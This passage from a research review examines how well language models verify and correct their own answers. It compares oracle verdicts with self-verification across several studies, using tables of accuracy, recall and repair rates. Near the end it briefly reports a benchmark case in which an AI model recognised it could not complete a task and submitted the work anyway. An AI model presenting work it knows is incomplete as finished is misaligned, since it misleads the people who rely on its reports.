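*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) derives the same balance for claims about chemicals and materials. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) applies it to systems that revise only when the model's confidence is low. Such revision can lower accuracy even when the confidence signal separates right from wrong answers better than chance, because the separation needed to raise accuracy depends on the starting accuracy and on the repair and damage rates. The paper also warns that noise in how a script extracts the answers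 can by itself make selective revision appear to help.

### Thought-ICS without an oracle

In the February version of their paper, Samanta and colleagues also ran Thought-ICS with the model judging its own answers. They tried a single check per round and three rules that combined nine checks.

| The loop continues if | Recall | Specificity | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
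| A single check finds the answer wrong | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks does | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of the nine do | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine do | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

About 52% of the first answers were right, so the last two columns describe groups of similar size. All four rules lowered accuracy overall. Requiring all nine checks to agree protected most right answers but let most wrong ones through. At the single-check rates, however, revision would help any model that starts below 36% accuracy.

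The table averages over rounds of correction, so its figures don't fit the one-round formula exactly. Under the strictest rule, for example, the models flagged 5.4% of right answers as wrong but changed 6.0% of right answers to wrong ones. The models' judgement also changed over the rounds. On problems that took more rounds, they caught more wrong answers but failed to recognize many right ones, so they revised those again and risked making them wrong.

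Samanta and colleagues found a partial remedy by looking at how each run ended. When the model accepted its own answer, it had made 2.5% of right first answers wrong and corrected 6.4% of wrong ones. The share of right first answers made wrong was 51.3% in runs that ended because the model called an answer wrong but then found no faulty step, and 77.4% in runs that used up all their rounds. The remedy, Thought-ICS-A, returns to the first answer whenever a run ends in either of the last two ways.

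The published scores allow a paired comparison on five of the six benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of all eight models, counting every problem equally.

| Source of the verdict | Free-form mathematics | CommonSenseQA and GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 38.3% | 59.9% |
| Oracle | 55.0% | 79.8% |
| Model | 35.2% | 60.8% |
| Model, with fallback to the first answer | 39.0% | 61.4% |

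Mathematics scores were about 20 points lower when the model's own judgement replaced the oracle, which turned a large gain into a small loss. The fallback recovered the loss but added less than a point beyond that. On the AIME problems, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 61% to 30% when it judged its own answers, and the fallback raised it to 63%.

Samanta and colleagues conclude that self-verification is the bottleneck. The comparison partly supports this, since the same models in the same loop did far better with perfect verdicts. However, the oracle could also pick a right answer out of as many as eleven, so some of the 20 points would have come from resampling alone. Samanta and colleagues also chose the two fallback conditions after seeing how often those endings turned right answers into wrong ones, so the fallback rule still needs a test on new problems.

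### One reviser, three verifiers

An earlier study comes closer to the clean design. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, to revise their own wrong solutions. To collect training data, they showed each model a correct solution and had it critique its own errors. They kept the critiques that led to a right answer and trained the same model on them.

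GPT-4, an oracle or a self-verifier then decided which answers to revise. The self-verifier was a copy of the model trained to classify solutions as right or wrong. The reviser ran once, at temperature 0, and saw only the question and the first solution. A given solution should therefore receive the same revision whichever verifier flags it, as the paired experiment requires.

| Model and test | First answer | Self-verifier | GPT-4 | Oracle |
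|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 36.3% | 36.7% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-7B, easy MATH problems | 27.1% | 27.1% | 39.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-7B, QASC (science) | 65.0% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, easy MATH problems | 23.8% | 23.8% | 26.5% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-13B, QASC | 65.9% | 65.6% | 68.1% | 78.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, RiddleSense (riddles) | 57.6% | 57.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to the verifier, and the table bears them out for the trained reviser. But the trained reviser was itself a large improvement. Gemma's results on GSM8K, where its first answers scored 36.3%, show how much each part mattered:

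| | Model's own verdict | Oracle's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reviser before training | 36.3% | 37.7% |
| Reviser after training | 36.7% | 47.4% |

Using a perfect verifier with the untrained reviser added 1.4 points, and training the reviser while keeping the weak verifier added 0.4 points. Making both changes added 11.1 points. The recovery formula multiplies detection by correction, so improving one does little while the other is close to zero. Even with an oracle, the trained reviser repaired only 17% of Gemma's errors on GSM8K.

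A further test, on a version of Llama-2-13B that scored 42.7% on GSM8K, shows that an ordinary measure of a verifier's accuracy can mislead. GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the self-verifier (59.7 against 47.3). Yet revision lowered the model's GSM8K score by 11.2 points when GPT-3.5 was the verifier and raised it by 0.1 with the self-verifier. The likely reason is that GPT-3.5 flagged too many correct answers, while the researchers had tuned the self-verifier's threshold to maximize final accuracy.

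GPT-4 avoided that damage, but it could solve most GSM8K problems itself, so someone with access to it would have little reason to use it only to check Gemma's answers.

### Why models accept their own mistakes

Newer work has looked for the cause of weak self-verification. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. A verifier model judged solutions written by itself, by other models in its family, or by models from other families. The study scored each pairing by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy. In the notation above, this is

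a · specificity / [a · specificity + (1 − a) · (1 − recall)] − a.

Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy improves when the solver keeps making fresh attempts until the verifier accepts one. In the example with 1,000 questions, it would be 10 points, while revision based on the same verdicts added only 0.8. A false alarm does less harm here because a model that solved a problem once can often solve it again. The estimate is for unlimited attempts, but it predicted the real gains well in tests with up to ten.

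Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a verifier in another model family. Better solvers were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and training for reasoning increased this tendency in both families that Lu and colleagues examined. They suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses an error during this check, it is likely to miss it again when it rechecks the solution.

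Verification helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check against the rules, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

Kumaran and colleagues studied internal confidence signals on factual questions. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer right or wrong, and then answered again. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its specificity for detecting errors was 98% and its recall only 32%. With so few false alarms, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model ran at temperature 0, which rules out lucky resampling as the cause.

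When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the old one as wrong. If an oracle identified every wrong answer, and Gemma changed 97% of them, as it did with those it flagged itself, a one-third success rate would raise accuracy to about 83%. That would roughly double the gain from Gemma's own judgement, but about two-thirds of the original errors would remain. This estimate assumes that the wrong answers Gemma kept are as easy to fix as those it changed.

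Kumaran and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on Gemma's internal activity just after each answer, before any request to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted which ones Gemma would flag with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals, including stated confidence. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random flagged error above a random unflagged one, so guessing scores 0.5. This result doesn't show that the probe would find the errors Gemma misses.

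The probe also weakly predicted which errors Gemma could repair. Among the wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe predicted successful repairs with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outward signals did no better than chance. A system could in principle use the probe to revise only the answers it is likely to repair.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models overlook errors because the errors are in their own text. He placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. In the simplest example, the model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in the user's message, but ends its turn without comment when the same mistake is in its own reply.

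Tsui's measure, the blind spot, is 1 minus the ratio of a model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on the user's errors. A model that reaches the right answer after 28% of its own errors and 80% of the user's has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the error but did not do so without the prompt.

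These were planted errors, which the model might never have made. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so most natural errors have another cause, possibly missing knowledge. Moving an error into the user's message also changes both its apparent author and the structure of the conversation, because the model gets a new turn in which to reply. Nobody asks the model to check anything, so a blind spot measures whether it corrects errors unprompted, which may differ from its recall when asked for a verdict.

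Training can improve detection directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then tested how accurately each version judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
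|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to judge solutions. That fits the two smaller models, but training the largest one to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it to judge did. Learning to judge improved solving more consistently. Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, with average accuracies within 1.5 points, and used far fewer tokens.

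### Cheap checks during reasoning

Ordinary software can supply some verdicts without an answer key. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, run an algebra program alongside the model. Whenever the model writes an equation, the program compares the numerical values of the two sides, which takes about 25 milliseconds. If they differ, a script stops the model, discards anything after the faulty line and adds a message that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two conflicting values. The model then continues from there.

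The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Without checks | With checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

Depending on the model, the program found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, and 21% to 51% of those answers ended up correct when it intervened. Its coverage is limited because it has no information about the problem, so it cannot detect a misread question, a poor strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise.

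The program also stopped many solutions that would have reached a right answer. When Elimelech and colleagues ran the same checks on Qwen3-30B's uninterrupted answers, the program flagged at least 53% of them, although only 37.6% were wrong, so it must have flagged at least about a quarter of the right answers. Accuracy rose anyway, which suggests that b was small. A model usually still finishes a good solution correctly after redoing one line, but it may abandon the solution if it has to reconsider its whole answer.

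This result shows that better error detection can raise accuracy without an oracle, but part of the benefit comes from locating the error, since the message also marks where it is. The word "Wait" may contribute as well, given its effect in Tsui's experiment. Adding the same kind of message after randomly chosen equations would show how much of the benefit depends on the check being correct.

### When a warning is not enough

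Some results suggest that detection is not the main obstacle. Li measured detection and unaided correction separately and found that Claude detected only 10% of its errors, compared with 82% for GPT-3.5. Yet both models corrected errors without help at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. If detection were the main obstacle, GPT-3.5 should have corrected errors at a much higher rate than Claude. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix.

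In their oracle test, Tao and colleagues told five models which of their answers were wrong. Most of the models still did no better than random guessing at correcting them, so those models needed more than better error detection.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models wrote answers with web references and used a tool to check whether each link worked. With GPT-5.1, 0.6% of the links in the final answers were dead. In preliminary runs with the smaller GPT-5-nano, the figure was 7.5%, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. The model called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

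*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* states in its title that detection is the bottleneck, but its repair step gives the model the correct reference value. The paper notes that without this value, a flagged claim improves only as often as a fresh attempt would succeed. For a fact the model hasn't learned, that is almost never, so detection recall can rise while accuracy stays the same.

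No published study appears to have tested the strongest current models both with and without an oracle. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 only without one. Reitich mentions parallel work by Liu and Meng that measures how often proprietary models correct and spoil their own answers, also only without an oracle. Newer models may notice a problem and still fail to act on it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it could not complete a task and submitted its work anyway. A paired test would show whether such models lose more accuracy by missing their errors or by failing to repair the ones they notice.
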